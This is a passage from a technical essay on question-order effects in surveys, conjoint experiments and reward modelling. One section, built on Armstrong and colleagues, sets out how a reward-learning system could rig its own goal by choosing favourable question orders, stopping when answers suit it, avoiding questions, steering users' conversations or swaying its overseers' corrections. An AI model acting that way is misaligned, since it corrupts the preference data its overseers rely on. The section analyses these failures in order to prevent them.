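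Fu and Li (2024), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, explain why choices in a survey can differ from choices outside it. In their model, people value an option by adding up their evaluations of its attributes, with weights that sum to one. A survey describes only a few attributes, so those few get most of the attention. If people gave equal weight to every attribute they considered, each would count for a third of the decision in a survey that listed three, but only a tenth in a real decision that involved ten.

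Fu and Li argue that surveys can therefore exaggerate the effect of an attribute, and that changing the weights can reverse it. Their model predicts that an effect will shrink or reverse as a survey lists more attributes, and they report that existing experiments and their own new ones support this. They also cite research in which voters punished corruption in a survey but didn't react when told the same thing about their own mayor. However, they acknowledge that an earlier study found a close match between survey choices and real behaviour. They attribute the match to people considering nearly the same attributes in both settings.

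An earlier question can shift attention in the same way. Someone who thinks about communist reporters without being interviewed might consider fairness, national security, both or neither, and we have no reason to expect any value of w to reproduce that mixture. To find out what people want in such a setting, a designer would need evidence from it, such as whether users keep a summary or rewrite it.

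### What conjoint experiments show about weights

Political scientists face a similar choice in *conjoint experiments*, which ask people to choose between two profiles, such as two election candidates, whose attributes the researcher draws at random. The usual result is the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE. For the effect of a candidate being a woman, it is

AMCE = Σ_x P(x) × [choice rate for a woman with x − choice rate for a man with x],

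where x is a combination of all the other attributes, including the opponent's, and P(x) is its weight. The formula has the same form as the order-averaged choice rate, with profiles in place of question orders. If voters treat women differently depending on their party or policies, changing P(x) can change the AMCE.

The parallel is limited to the choice of weights. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) lists the absence of carryover between comparisons among the standard assumptions for estimating an AMCE, and question-order effects violate that assumption.

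Researchers have usually given every profile the same weight. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed conjoint experiments in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% of the articles gave profiles equal weight. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice of distribution. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of preferences about infographics, still draws every attribute independently with equal probabilities. According to its appendix, this can produce pairs in which one design is better in every respect.

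De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed a 2019 experiment by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 people each chose one candidate for Congress or the presidency from each of ten pairs. The candidates' 13 attributes were drawn at random, so two-thirds of the hypothetical Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with three of the 296 real Republican legislators whom de la Cuesta and colleagues could classify.

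They replaced the equal weights with weights based on the characteristics of members of the 115th Congress. The table shows how much being a woman changes a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

| Profiles | Effect of being a woman | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | −0.1 | −1.7 to 1.5 |
| Realistic Republicans | −2.0 | −3.5 to −0.4 |
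| Realistic Democrats | +5.7 | 4.1 to 7.3 |

The original experiment seemed to show that gender made little difference in congressional elections. With realistic profiles, Republican women had a disadvantage and Democratic women had an advantage. Party alone explained less than a fifth of the change for Democrats. The rest came from small contributions by many attributes, so a designer who matched only party, the most obvious attribute, would have missed most of the change.

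These results are less certain than the intervals suggest. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the original answers, treated it as the truth, and used it to simulate a new survey with realistic candidates. The intervals for realistic profiles therefore leave out the uncertainty in the fitted model. The paper's direct estimates from the original data, with both offices combined, were −2.9 points for Republicans and +2.8 for Democrats, and both intervals included zero.

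Ham and colleagues applied the test from their immigration example to the same survey and found that gender did matter in the congressional comparisons. This gives some further support to the idea that the average was near zero because effects in different directions offset each other, though it doesn't replicate the result in new data.

For presidential candidates, realistic profiles made little difference, and women had a disadvantage of about 2.4 points with equal weights. The realistic profiles were just as far from equal weights as before, but gender interacted little with the other attributes. The same is true of question orders. If π is the order distribution used in the survey, π* is the target distribution and m(s) is the choice rate under order s, the averages differ by

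Σ_s [π*(s) − π(s)] × m(s).

Moving the journalists survey from equal weights to 90% communist-first changes the average by 0.4 × 37 − 0.4 × 73, a fall of about 14 points. The change would be zero if the two rates were equal.

### When no natural target exists

De la Cuesta and colleagues also reanalysed a 2017 experiment by Peterson with 1,059 respondents. It tested how people's preference for candidates from their own party changes with how much they know about the candidates. Each profile showed the candidate's party and a random selection of nine other attributes. There was no obvious real-world distribution to copy, so de la Cuesta and colleagues compared two invented ones, one in which voters saw each of the other attributes 20% of the time and one in which they saw each 80% of the time.

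Sharing the voter's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 62 points in the low-information setting and 38 points in the high-information setting. The candidates' positions on abortion and government spending accounted for most of the difference. Reporting both figures is more useful here than choosing a single average because it shows readers which assumption changes the result and lets them decide which setting resembles their own.

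A designer can treat question orders in the same way. For example, one average could describe people who encounter the target question first, and another those who encounter it after several related questions. If both averages lead to the same decision, the designer doesn't need to settle which is right.

Even when a real setting exists, its records may not be enough to estimate how often each complete order occurs. Ten questions have millions of possible orders, but only 90 pairs in which one question directly follows another. If only the directly preceding question affects an answer, the study's orders need only match the real setting in how often each pair occurs and how often each question comes first.

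De la Cuesta and colleagues make a similar simplification when they know how common each attribute is but not how often attributes occur together. They draw each attribute separately from its real-world distribution. This gives the correct AMCE if no effect depends on a combination of three or more attributes. To check this assumption for the gender results, they added several three-way combinations to the model, and the estimates barely changed.

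An approximate target may therefore be good enough. De la Cuesta and colleagues also replaced some of their data on elected politicians with data on all candidates, and the results changed little. Abandoning equal weights improved the results more than choosing between similar realistic distributions did. A designer with imperfect records could similarly try several plausible order distributions and compare the results.

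### Changing the weights after collecting the answers

A designer who has already assigned equal numbers of people to each order can reweight the answers to match a different order distribution, as in the earlier 80/20 example. For a 90/10 target, answers from the 90% order get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and answers from the 10% order get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

De la Cuesta and colleagues measure the loss of precision with a standard formula for the *effective sample size*, the equivalent number of equally weighted answers:

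effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

With 1,000 people, the weights add up to 500 × 1.8 + 500 × 0.2 = 1,000, and their squares add up to 500 × 3.24 + 500 × 0.04 = 1,640. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000²/1,640, or about 610. In the journalists survey, the 95% margin of error for the reweighted 41% would be about 3.8 percentage points. If the designer had assigned 900 people to one order and 100 to the other from the start, it would be about 3.0 points.

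The loss is larger when the survey is less balanced than the target.

| Orders used in the survey | Sample left for a 50/50 target | Sample left for a 90/10 target | Sample left for a 10/90 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 100% | 61% | 61% |
| 90/10 | 36% | 100% | 12% |
| 100/0 | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible |

With two orders, a balanced survey keeps at least half of its effective sample whatever the target weights are. This is a good reason to collect equal numbers of answers in each order, even if the designer doesn't plan to report an equal-weight average. If the target weights are certain, assigning the orders in those proportions from the start is more efficient.

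With many orders, the loss of precision can be severe because few people get any particular order. In the gender experiment, which had 13 attributes, adjusting the original data gave an interval for realistic Republicans about three times as wide as the simulated new survey did. The loss was smaller in Peterson's experiment, where each attribute was either shown or hidden.

Reweighting can't recover an order that nobody received. Its share of the survey is zero, so calculating its weight would require dividing by zero.

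Even when one order was never asked, the answers collected under the others limit what the average could be. Suppose everyone in the journalists survey had heard the communist question first, and the other order had a weight of 10% in the target average. Support under the missing order could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the average would be between 33% and 43%, which establishes a majority against admission. If the missing order had half the weight, the range would be about 19% to 69%. To tell which side had the majority, the designer would then need new interviews or an assumption about how the missing order affects answers.

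### When earlier answers choose the next question

Some systems, like the algorithm in the study of hospital beds, use each person's earlier answers to choose the next question. This can save time if some questions are much more informative than others. In *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019) studied a method that represents each person's opinions with a few numbers and asks whichever question will reduce the uncertainty in those numbers most. It then predicts the answers to questions it hasn't asked. In simulations with a large American election survey, it needed about 10 questions to match the accuracy of 20 asked in random order.

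Zhang and colleagues worried that this could bias the answers, so they measured order effects in a Facebook survey that put 53 questions to 11,793 users in random order. For each question, they estimated how much the average answer differed between the beginning and the end of the survey. To see how large a difference chance could produce, they shuffled the recorded orders 200 times and repeated the estimates. Several questions had larger effects than chance would explain, the largest about 0.3 standard deviations.

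The researchers also looked for effects of the directly preceding question. About 10% of the possible question pairs seemed to show one, usually smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. But different pairs showed effects when they used different positions in the survey, so they concluded that they had not found large, persistent effects.

Zhang and colleagues consider the position effects small compared with the accuracy gained by asking better questions. This is reasonable for predicting individual answers, but a small effect can still change a close majority. When opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split, 0.3 standard deviations is 15 percentage points. The estimate also covers only the roughly 30% of people who finished the survey, and those who gave up may have reacted differently to a long questionnaire.

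In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned more than 12,000 people to answer a 33-question survey in an order chosen by the method, an order designed mainly by an expert, or a random order. Both of the first two orders changed some average answers by up to about 0.3 standard deviations compared with the random order. The method's order also led more people to quit, perhaps because it put controversial questions first.

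This experiment tested the simpler version of the method, in which the algorithm gives everyone the same question order because the best next question doesn't depend on earlier answers. Zhang and colleagues also simulated a version that adapts to each person's previous answers, and there a question about approval of President Obama came anywhere from second to 20th.

Adaptive orders can create an apparent order effect where none exists. Suppose half of a population has an 80% chance of saying yes to question B and the other half has a 20% chance, whatever the order. An opening question reveals which half each person belongs to. The system then asks the first half A before B, and the second half B before A. B gets 80% support when it follows A and 20% when it precedes A, a gap of 60 points.

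To separate opinions from order effects, the system needs to choose some questions at random and record the probability of each choice. The analyst can then multiply these probabilities to get the probability of the whole sequence and use it for reweighting. Zhang and colleagues suggest occasional random questions as one way to reduce the bias from larger order effects. In simulations of their method's accuracy, they chose a question at random 5% of the time.

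Such a small amount of randomness would make reweighting very inefficient. If the system has two possible next questions and chooses between them at random 5% of the time, the one it favours less comes up only 2.5% of the time. Reweighting to a 50/50 choice would leave an effective sample size of about 10% of the actual one, and after two such choices, about 1%. Interviewing a separate group in a fully random question order would often be a better use of interviews.

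### Can a learner choose favourable orders?

Zhang and colleagues' method is designed to learn as much as possible about each person. A system that also earns reward from what it learns could have a different aim, since some reward functions are easier to satisfy than others. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem using the example of a child who asks a parent for career advice.

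The child will become either a banker or a doctor, and takes the first parent's answer as final. It earns 10 points for becoming a banker if that is its goal, but only 1 point for becoming a doctor if that is its goal. The child would earn more if the answer were "banker", and whether it can get that answer depends on what it knows about its parents.

| What the child knows | What changes if it asks the other parent | Type of learning process |
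|---|---|---|
| Both parents will say the same thing, but the child doesn't know which | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | The answer may change, but the chance of each answer stays the same | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | The child can choose its own goal | Riggable |

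A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the learner can discover but not change. It is *unriggable* if the learner's actions can't change the expected reward function, which is the average of the reward functions it might learn, weighted by their probabilities. Otherwise, it is *riggable*. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

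They use a game of chess to show why the difference matters. A coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black, and the program's goal is to win. Before the toss, the program can reverse its goal, so that it earns reward when its opponent wins. The chance that its reward function favours white is still 50%, so the process is unriggable. But the program will reverse its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

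Riggable processes can lead to stranger behaviour. In simulations, an agent had to reach either money or a stethoscope, and it lost 0.1 points with each move. When it knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it went to the mother to get the answer "banker" before collecting the money. This earned 9.5 points, compared with 9.9 for going straight to the money. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking them and took the money, because its goal still counted as uncertain.

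A learner that controls the question order in the journalists survey is in the same position as the child. Suppose it adopts the majority view as its goal and can satisfy supporters of admission more easily than opponents. If it knows about the order effect, it will ask the American question first, find 73% support, and adopt the easier goal. If it thought each order equally likely to favour admission, its choice of order wouldn't change the expected result. A small pilot study that revealed the order effect could therefore make an unriggable process riggable.

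This incentive exists only if the system influences the questions while it is being optimised for the reward. If developers finish the reward model before optimising the system, the system has no opportunity to do this unless they later collect more answers that it can affect.

Drawing question orders at random from a fixed distribution, in a way the learner can't affect, removes the incentive to choose favourable orders. In a large sample with equal weights, the result is 55% whatever the learner does, because it depends only on the fixed weights and how people would answer under each order. The process is therefore uninfluenceable with respect to question order.

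The random draw must also decide which person gets which order, because fixing only the number of people who get each order leaves measured support dependent on who those people are. If the order effect was monotone, 36% of the population gave an answer that depended on the order. A learner that could recognise these people could ask all of them the American question first and fill the communist-first half of the sample with people who answer the same way under both orders. Measured support would then be 73%, even though the orders were still split 50/50. If the learner instead asked all the order-dependent people the communist question first, measured support would be 37%.

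The learner may have other ways to influence the result:

- It could stop asking when the answers happen to favour an easy goal. Molitor and colleagues describe *confidence sequences*, ranges that have, for example, a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size at once. Using them limits how often the learner can mislead people by choosing when to stop.
- It could avoid asking a question at all, like the agent that took the money. Someone else must therefore decide which questions to ask.
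- It could change people's opinions before they answer. Randomizing the order does nothing to prevent this.

Deployment-matched orders create a further risk if the designer keeps updating their weights from recent conversations. A chatbot affects which topics its users discuss and in what order, so it could change the weights by steering those conversations. Using records from before the chatbot's release prevents this, though the records will gradually become outdated.

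Armstrong and colleagues propose a more general solution, which they explain with a reward function written in an envelope. An agent that must follow whatever the envelope contains in an hour can write its own instructions, but it gains nothing by changing the contents if it must follow what the envelope would have contained had nobody turned the agent on. For question orders, the designer could define the reward by the answers people would have given under the fixed order distribution if the learner had not influenced them. Those answers are hard to determine, and doing so might require interviewing people who haven't used the system.

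Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers therefore have to choose between keeping the order distribution fixed and being able to correct a poor choice later. If they allow corrections, the system could benefit from influencing which corrections they make.

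## Can question order be modelled as a nuisance parameter instead?

A reward learner can model order effects instead of averaging over them. The order effect then becomes a *nuisance parameter*, a quantity the analyst has to estimate because it affects the data, but isn't trying to learn about. This works well for option order. For question order, the answers show how far a preference moves between orders, but not which order, if any, leaves it undistorted, so the designer still has to choose a target.

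### Adding order to the Bradley-Terry model

An extended Bradley-Terry model adds up to three terms to the reward difference:

log-odds of a over b = r(a) − r(b) + position term + preceding-question term + person term.

A term is positive if it pushes people towards a and negative if it pushes them towards b. The position term could capture tiredness late in a session, the preceding-question term captures carryover, and the person term captures an annotator's leanings.

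In the journalists survey, let a be "admit communist reporters" and b be "refuse them". If the reward difference is −0.53, the model predicts 37% support when this question comes first. Asking the American question first adds 1.53 to the difference, which raises the prediction to 73%. Data from two orders can't separate the effect of position from carryover, so the model needs only one term for both.

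Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver extended the Bradley-Terry model in this way in 1977, to allow for the order of the two options within a pair. Home advantage in sport is a familiar example. If teams i and j have strengths π_i and π_j, the chance that i wins at home is

γπ_i / (γπ_i + π_j).

The log-odds are then log π_i − log π_j + log γ, which is the ordinary model plus a constant. If γ is 1.5, the home team wins 60% of games between equal teams. Standard software, including the package that *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes, can fit such effects.

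One constant is enough in sport because the advantage always goes to the home team, and teams take turns playing at home. The effect of question order has no such fixed direction. The American question pushes people towards "admit", while another question might push them towards "refuse", so each ordered pair of questions may need its own term. A survey with 20 questions could need 380 of them. A designer could use fewer terms by grouping questions, for instance by assuming any earlier question about accuracy gives the same push towards the more accurate response. The model would then need less data, if the assumption is roughly true.

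### Recent models with order terms

In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) apply the home-advantage model to language models that judge other systems' responses. They let each judge have its own score for every response and its own bonus for whichever response appears first. They collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, showing the responses in both orders.

They also prove when the data can separate the bonus from the scores. Suppose a company compares its new system only with its old one, and always shows the new response first. Raising every new response's score by 1 and lowering the bonus by 1 leaves the predictions unchanged, so no amount of data can separate the two. Showing some pairs in both orders solves this. For any such pair a and b, the log-odds of preferring a when a is first plus the log-odds of preferring b when b is first equals twice the bonus, because the scores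 cancel.

A loop of comparisons can also be enough to estimate the bonus, even if each pair appears in only one order. If a is shown first against b, b first against c, and c first against a, the three log-odds of the first response winning add up to three times the bonus. But this assumes that the preferences contain no real cycle. If each first response wins two-thirds of the time, the model gives all three responses equal scores and a first-place bonus of 0.69. The balanced cycle of summaries would produce the same data even if display order had no effect.

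*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how leaving out the order term can make a biased judge look like a poor judge of quality. Its model gives each judge a *sensitivity*, which multiplies the difference in quality between two responses. One judge, shown the same pairs in both orders, chose the first response more than 99% of the time. A model without an order term ranked that judge's sensitivity 17th out of 18, although such extreme bias makes it hard to tell how well the judge can recognise quality.

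Including order in the model improved predictions on new data in all four datasets, reducing log loss by 14% to 23%. This shows that display order affects the judges and that the model captures some of the effect. Agreement with people is a better test of the scores. On one benchmark, including order moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1, matching the ranking from human votes.

Recent models of human annotators focus on how careful or competent people are. One model in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) has a commitment parameter that runs from 0, for someone who answers at random, to 1, for someone who follows the Bradley-Terry model. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) learns rewards together with each worker's competence, but leaves out item position. Neither model has a separate term for the preceding question, nor does the rater-state model of Kopteva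 and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. A model with only a competence term could therefore misclassify an annotator who is strongly affected by question order as careless.

### Why the modelled reward differs from the average

Suppose the reward difference between a and b is 1. Order 1 adds 2 to the log-odds, and order 2 subtracts 2.

| | Log-odds of a over b | Choice rate for a |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 3 | 95.3% |
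| Order 2 | −1 | 26.9% |
| Average of the two log-odds | 1 | 73.1% |
| Average of the two choice rates | 0.45 | 61.1% |

Modelling the order effect gives a reward difference of 1, while pooling the answers gives 0.45. The pooled figure is smaller because choice rates flatten out near 100%. An order that pushes people towards a raises the rate of choosing a from 73% to 95%, but an equal push towards b lowers it to 27%.

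If the model is right, people choose a 61% of the time across an equal mix of the two orders and would choose it 73% of the time if the push were zero, though it isn't zero in either order.

The mix of orders affects only the pooled figure. If 30% of people get order 1 and 70% get order 2, the pooled rate falls to 0.3 × 95.3% + 0.7 × 26.9%, or 47.4%. The pooled reward difference is then −0.10, so the learner ranks b higher, while the modelled difference is still 1. Modelling order is therefore useful when a dataset has unequal numbers of answers under each order.

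Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the shrinkage when two options are nearly equal and both orders are equally common. For two equally good options, let D be the share of people who choose an option when the order favours it minus the share who choose it when the order works against it. Pooling multiplies small reward differences by about 1 − D². With pushes of +2 and −2, 88% would choose an option when the order favours it and 12% when it doesn't, so D is 0.76 and the formula gives 0.42, close to the 0.45 in the example. In their data on AI judges, the formula very accurately predicted how the shrinkage varied between judges.

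Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking if the same pushes apply to every pair and the orders have equal weight. But it can affect later training, which magnifies differences in reward. If β is 3 and the original model gives a and b equally often, a reward difference of 1 makes the trained model give a about 20 times as often as b, while a difference of 0.45 makes it give a only about four times as often.

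Larger differences shrink proportionally less, so one set of rewards usually can't match all the pooled rates, as Cai and colleagues point out. Suppose c has a reward 1 below b, and the same two pushes apply. The pooled difference is 0.45 between a and b, 0.45 between b and c, and 1.05 between a and c. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the last difference would have to be 0.90, the sum of the first two.

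Differences between people cause the same shrinkage. If half the population always has a push of +2 towards a and the other half −2, the pooled rate is again 61%, even though order has no effect. Adding a person term can therefore increase the estimated reward difference on its own. When each person answers a question only once, the analyst also has to assume how these pushes vary across the population, because one answer is too little to estimate a person's push.

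### The missing zero point

The example assumed that the pushes were +2 and −2. In practice, the analyst sees only the choice rates. Suppose the log-odds of a over b are +2 under order 1 and −1 under order 2. The model fits these two numbers with three unknowns: the reward difference and a push for each order. Analysts solve this by adding a rule for the pushes, called a *normalization*.

| Normalization | "Order-free" reward difference | Push from order 1 | Push from order 2 |
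|---|---|---|---|
| The pushes add up to zero | 0.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Order 1 has no push | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Order 2 has no push | −1 | +3 | 0 |

All three versions predict that 88% choose a under order 1 and 27% under order 2, so they fit any dataset equally well. A reward difference of 5 with pushes of −3 and −6 would fit just as well. Yet a has the higher reward in the first two versions, and b has the higher reward in the third.

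Requiring the pushes to add up to zero amounts to averaging the log-odds with equal weights. A designer who expects order 1 only 20% of the time in deployment could instead weight the pushes by 0.2 and 0.8, which gives a weighted average log-odds of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4. Treating order 1 or order 2 as the baseline gives that order all the weight. Fitting the model therefore requires the same choice of target as averaging does.

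In the journalists survey, the equal-weight model gives a reward difference of 0.23, or 56% support, compared with 0.20 and 55% from pooling the answers. Modelling the order barely changes the result because neither choice rate is extreme. The choice of baseline matters far more, since it can put the difference anywhere from −0.53 to 0.99.

An analyst may make this choice without noticing. The statistics language R uses the alphabetically first category as the baseline by default. If the two orders are labelled "American first" and "communist first", the estimated reward difference will be 0.99 in favour of admitting communist reporters, but renaming the categories could change the sign.

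Adding a penalty on large pushes also produces a single answer, but the penalty determines which one. In the example with log-odds of +2 and −1, a small penalty on the squares of the pushes gives 0.5. If the survey includes a third order with log-odds of +2, the same penalty gives 1. As with an equal-weight average, the result depends on which orders the designer happened to include.

Analysts customarily make the scores in a paired-comparison model add up to zero, as Singh and Davidov explain. This normalization is harmless because it only fixes the scores' overall level, whereas normalizing the order effects changes the differences between scores.

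Option order has a more natural zero point than question order. Swapping two responses on the screen moves the first-place bonus from one to the other, so we can define the order-free reward as the difference between the responses when neither gets the bonus. Question order usually lacks this symmetry, so it has no obvious midpoint.

### Separating preferences from biases

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general version of this problem. It models a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The simplest proof uses a planner that ignores the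 reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

Take a respondent who would refuse communist reporters when that question comes first and admit them when it comes second. At least five explanations fit:

- The person wants to admit them and makes a mistake when asked first.
- The person wants to refuse them and makes a mistake when asked second.
- The person wants a different policy in each order and makes no mistakes.
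- The person doesn't care and answers out of habit.
- The person wants the opposite of each answer and is wrong both times.

Even perfect knowledge of what the person would say in every situation leaves all five open. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve the ambiguity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. "Doesn't care" needs little more than a description of the behaviour, while a realistic account is longer because it also has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't rule out the explanation that the person is always wrong.

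These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. The claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples of human bias.

The Bradley-Terry model already excludes the last two explanations as general accounts of behaviour, because it assumes that people are more likely to choose options with higher rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*. They express a view about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone can't supply that view. A normalization for order effects is another normative assumption. It settles a much smaller question than the theorem raises, but the answer can still determine which option a system prefers.

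*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay about the same result, compares it with physics. If two theories always make identical predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one a physicist uses. It does matter which reward a system learns, because it will choose a if it learns a difference of 2 and b if it learns −1.

Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgments of their own values also vary, and they cite question order as one cause. Asking people which of their answers was the mistake could therefore produce another order effect. People might call the refusal a mistake after a question about fairness, but call admission a mistake after a question about spying.

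### Evidence that could fix the zero point

A designer can look for evidence beyond the original answers by giving people a stake in their choices, for instance by letting them use the response they choose for a real task. If this makes them weigh the options more carefully but doesn't change the effect of each order, both log-odds should move towards the option they prefer. A change from +2 and −1 to +2.4 and −0.6 would then suggest that they prefer a. The inference fails if the stake also changes the size of the order effects. Few people have any personal stake in a question about foreign reporters, and larger stakes didn't eliminate the preference reversals that Slovic reviewed.

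Giving people more time to reflect could provide stronger evidence. If they then gave the same answers under both orders, the designer could set the reward difference to match those answers. Goldin and Reck note that when a change in conditions makes everyone consistent, the choices reveal the whole population's preferences, provided that the change doesn't affect what people want and that consistent choices reflect preferences. But the reflection instructions for the moral dilemmas didn't make everyone's answers consistent across orders.

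Researchers could also bring people back later and reverse the question order. They would need a control group that repeats the original order, because people often change their answers anyway. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of AI responses after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but it suggests that many changed answers in such a study could be unrelated to the new order.

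A third kind of evidence comes from making people less susceptible to the order, as in the earlier example with unrelated questions. Suppose that putting such questions between two related ones changes the log-odds as follows:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related questions next to each other | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Unrelated questions in between | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

The order 1 figure fell by 0.2 and the order 2 figure rose by 1. If both order effects keep shrinking in proportion to each other, the two figures will meet at 1.5, which is then the order-free reward difference. The equal-weight normalization would have given 0.5.

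Goldin and Reck suggest checking that such a change has no influence of its own by making it where there is no framing effect and seeing whether choices move. In the journalists survey, researchers could ask the unrelated questions before the communist one, without asking about American reporters. If support differed from its usual level when the communist question comes first, the unrelated questions would be a poor way to set the zero point.

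Evidence about how people reach their answers may help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and believe that her cards are better, or she may want Bob to win and infer from his confidence that his cards are better. Both motives lead her to call, but her reasoning would reveal which one she has. Asking survey respondents for their reasons is a rough equivalent, although they may make up the reasons afterwards.

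### Precision and the risk of a wrong model

Modelling the order effect can reduce the number of people needed when many comparisons share the same effect. In the earlier example, the reward difference is 1 and the pushes are +2 and −2. With 100 people answering under each order, estimating the two log-odds separately and averaging them gives a standard error of about 0.26 for the reward difference. If other comparisons have already established the pushes, the standard error falls to about 0.20. Matching this without the model would take about 65% more people.

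The shared pushes that provide this saving bias the estimate for any comparison they don't apply to. Suppose order has no effect on one pair, and 73% choose a under both orders. The true reward difference is 1, and pooling the answers gives 1. A model that assumes pushes of +2 and −2 gives 1.93, because it corrects for an effect that isn't there.

An analyst with enough answers could detect this error, since the model predicts 98% under one order and 48% under the other. In a preference dataset with one or two answers per comparison, the analyst can check large groups of pairs this way, but not individual pairs. Checking the fit can't detect a poor normalization, because the model makes the same predictions under every normalization.

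Even with better estimation methods, the designer still has to decide first which order-free reward to estimate. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses the time people take to choose as extra evidence about their preferences. Its loss function keeps small errors in the response-time model from biasing the learned reward. Once the designer has chosen an order-free reward, a similar method might protect it from small errors in estimated order effects.

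Another approach is to change how people answer so that their answers fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare sequences of actions. Training people to follow a particular preference model made their choices fit it closely, while changing only the wording of the question had less consistent effects. In a follow-up, people who had to apply their training to a new task didn't conform to one of the models, perhaps because they were tired.

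The researchers intended to change how people expressed their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Designers could similarly train annotators to judge each comparison as if it were the first. If the training worked, the order effect would shrink and the model would fit better, but the designers would have chosen first-position answers as the target.

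## What does reporting a separate preference for each order offer?

Averaging requires weights for the orders, and modelling the order effect requires a normalization. A designer with no good reason to choose particular weights or a particular normalization can report a separate preference for each order. The result is an *order-indexed preference set*, a collection of order-conditional preferences, each labelled with its order. The set shows which comparisons hold under every order, but it often doesn't determine what a system should do about the others.

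For the journalists survey, the set has two entries, one for each question order. American reporters have more support than communist reporters in both. Support for admitting communist reporters is 37% in one entry and 73% in the other, so whether a majority would admit them depends on the order.

Distributional preference learning also keeps a range for each option, but it drops the order labels, so it can't show which summary each order puts first in the balanced cycle.

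### Rankings that every order shares

Economists have developed this idea for choices in general. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) write c(A, f) for the option a person chooses from a set A in frame f. Their examples of frames include the order of names on a ballot and a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue. They rank x above y if the person chooses x from the pair in every frame.

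In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) independently developed a stricter version, the *unambiguous choice relation*. It ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, regardless of the other options or the conditions.

The relevant conditions are those that affect the choice but not the thing chosen. To tell the two apart, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. A red car is still red if a planner picks it, so colour is a feature of the car. Question order is usually a condition of the choice, since the reader of a summary never sees the annotator's questionnaire. It would be a feature of the option if an earlier question changed what people took the later one to mean.

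Bernheim and Rangel prove that their relation can't contain a cycle. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a, and a person had to choose one of the three. They couldn't choose b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. That would rule out every option, so the three rankings can't all hold.

The proof needs choices from sets of three, but many preference datasets contain only pairs. In the earlier example where each question about the summaries brought its own criterion to mind, everyone chose a over b, b over c and c over a under every order, so a relation based on those pairs alone is a cycle. Letting people choose from all three summaries would break the cycle, because if anyone picked a, it would no longer be true that nobody picks a when c is available.

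Cycles are also impossible if people's choices under each order follow a ranking. The shared relation then consists of the preferences common to all those rankings. If a ranks above b and b ranks above c under every order, then a also ranks above c under every order.

| Rankings under the different orders | Shared by every order | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c and b, a, c | a above c, b above c | a and b |
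| a, b, c and b, c, a and c, a, b | Nothing | All three pairs |
| a, b, c and c, b, a | Nothing | All three pairs |

The second row is the balanced cycle. Averaging the choices produced a loop and Bradley-Terry produced a tie, while the overlap leaves all three summaries unranked.

Two options can be unranked without being equally good. Suppose a has utility 10 under order 1 and 3 under order 2, while b has 6 and 5. Raising a's utilities to 11 and 4 makes it better than the old a under both orders. If b were exactly as good as the old a, the improved a would also be better than b. It isn't, because b still has the higher utility under order 2.

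The overlap can be small, but Bernheim and Rangel show that no other relation can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice, that is, declaring that the person could have done better with another option in the same set. They also show that the relation approaches an ordinary complete preference as the inconsistencies in people's choices shrink.

Bouacida and Martin tested this relation on standard laboratory and field data in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*. They also tested the transitive core, a rule that Nishimura (2018) proposed in *The transitive core* for inferring preferences from choices that contain mistakes. The relation and the transitive core both typically left little ambiguity about what to select. This is encouraging, but data on ordinary choices can't show how much the relation would still rank if people answered the same questions in dozens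 of orders.

### What the overlap leaves out

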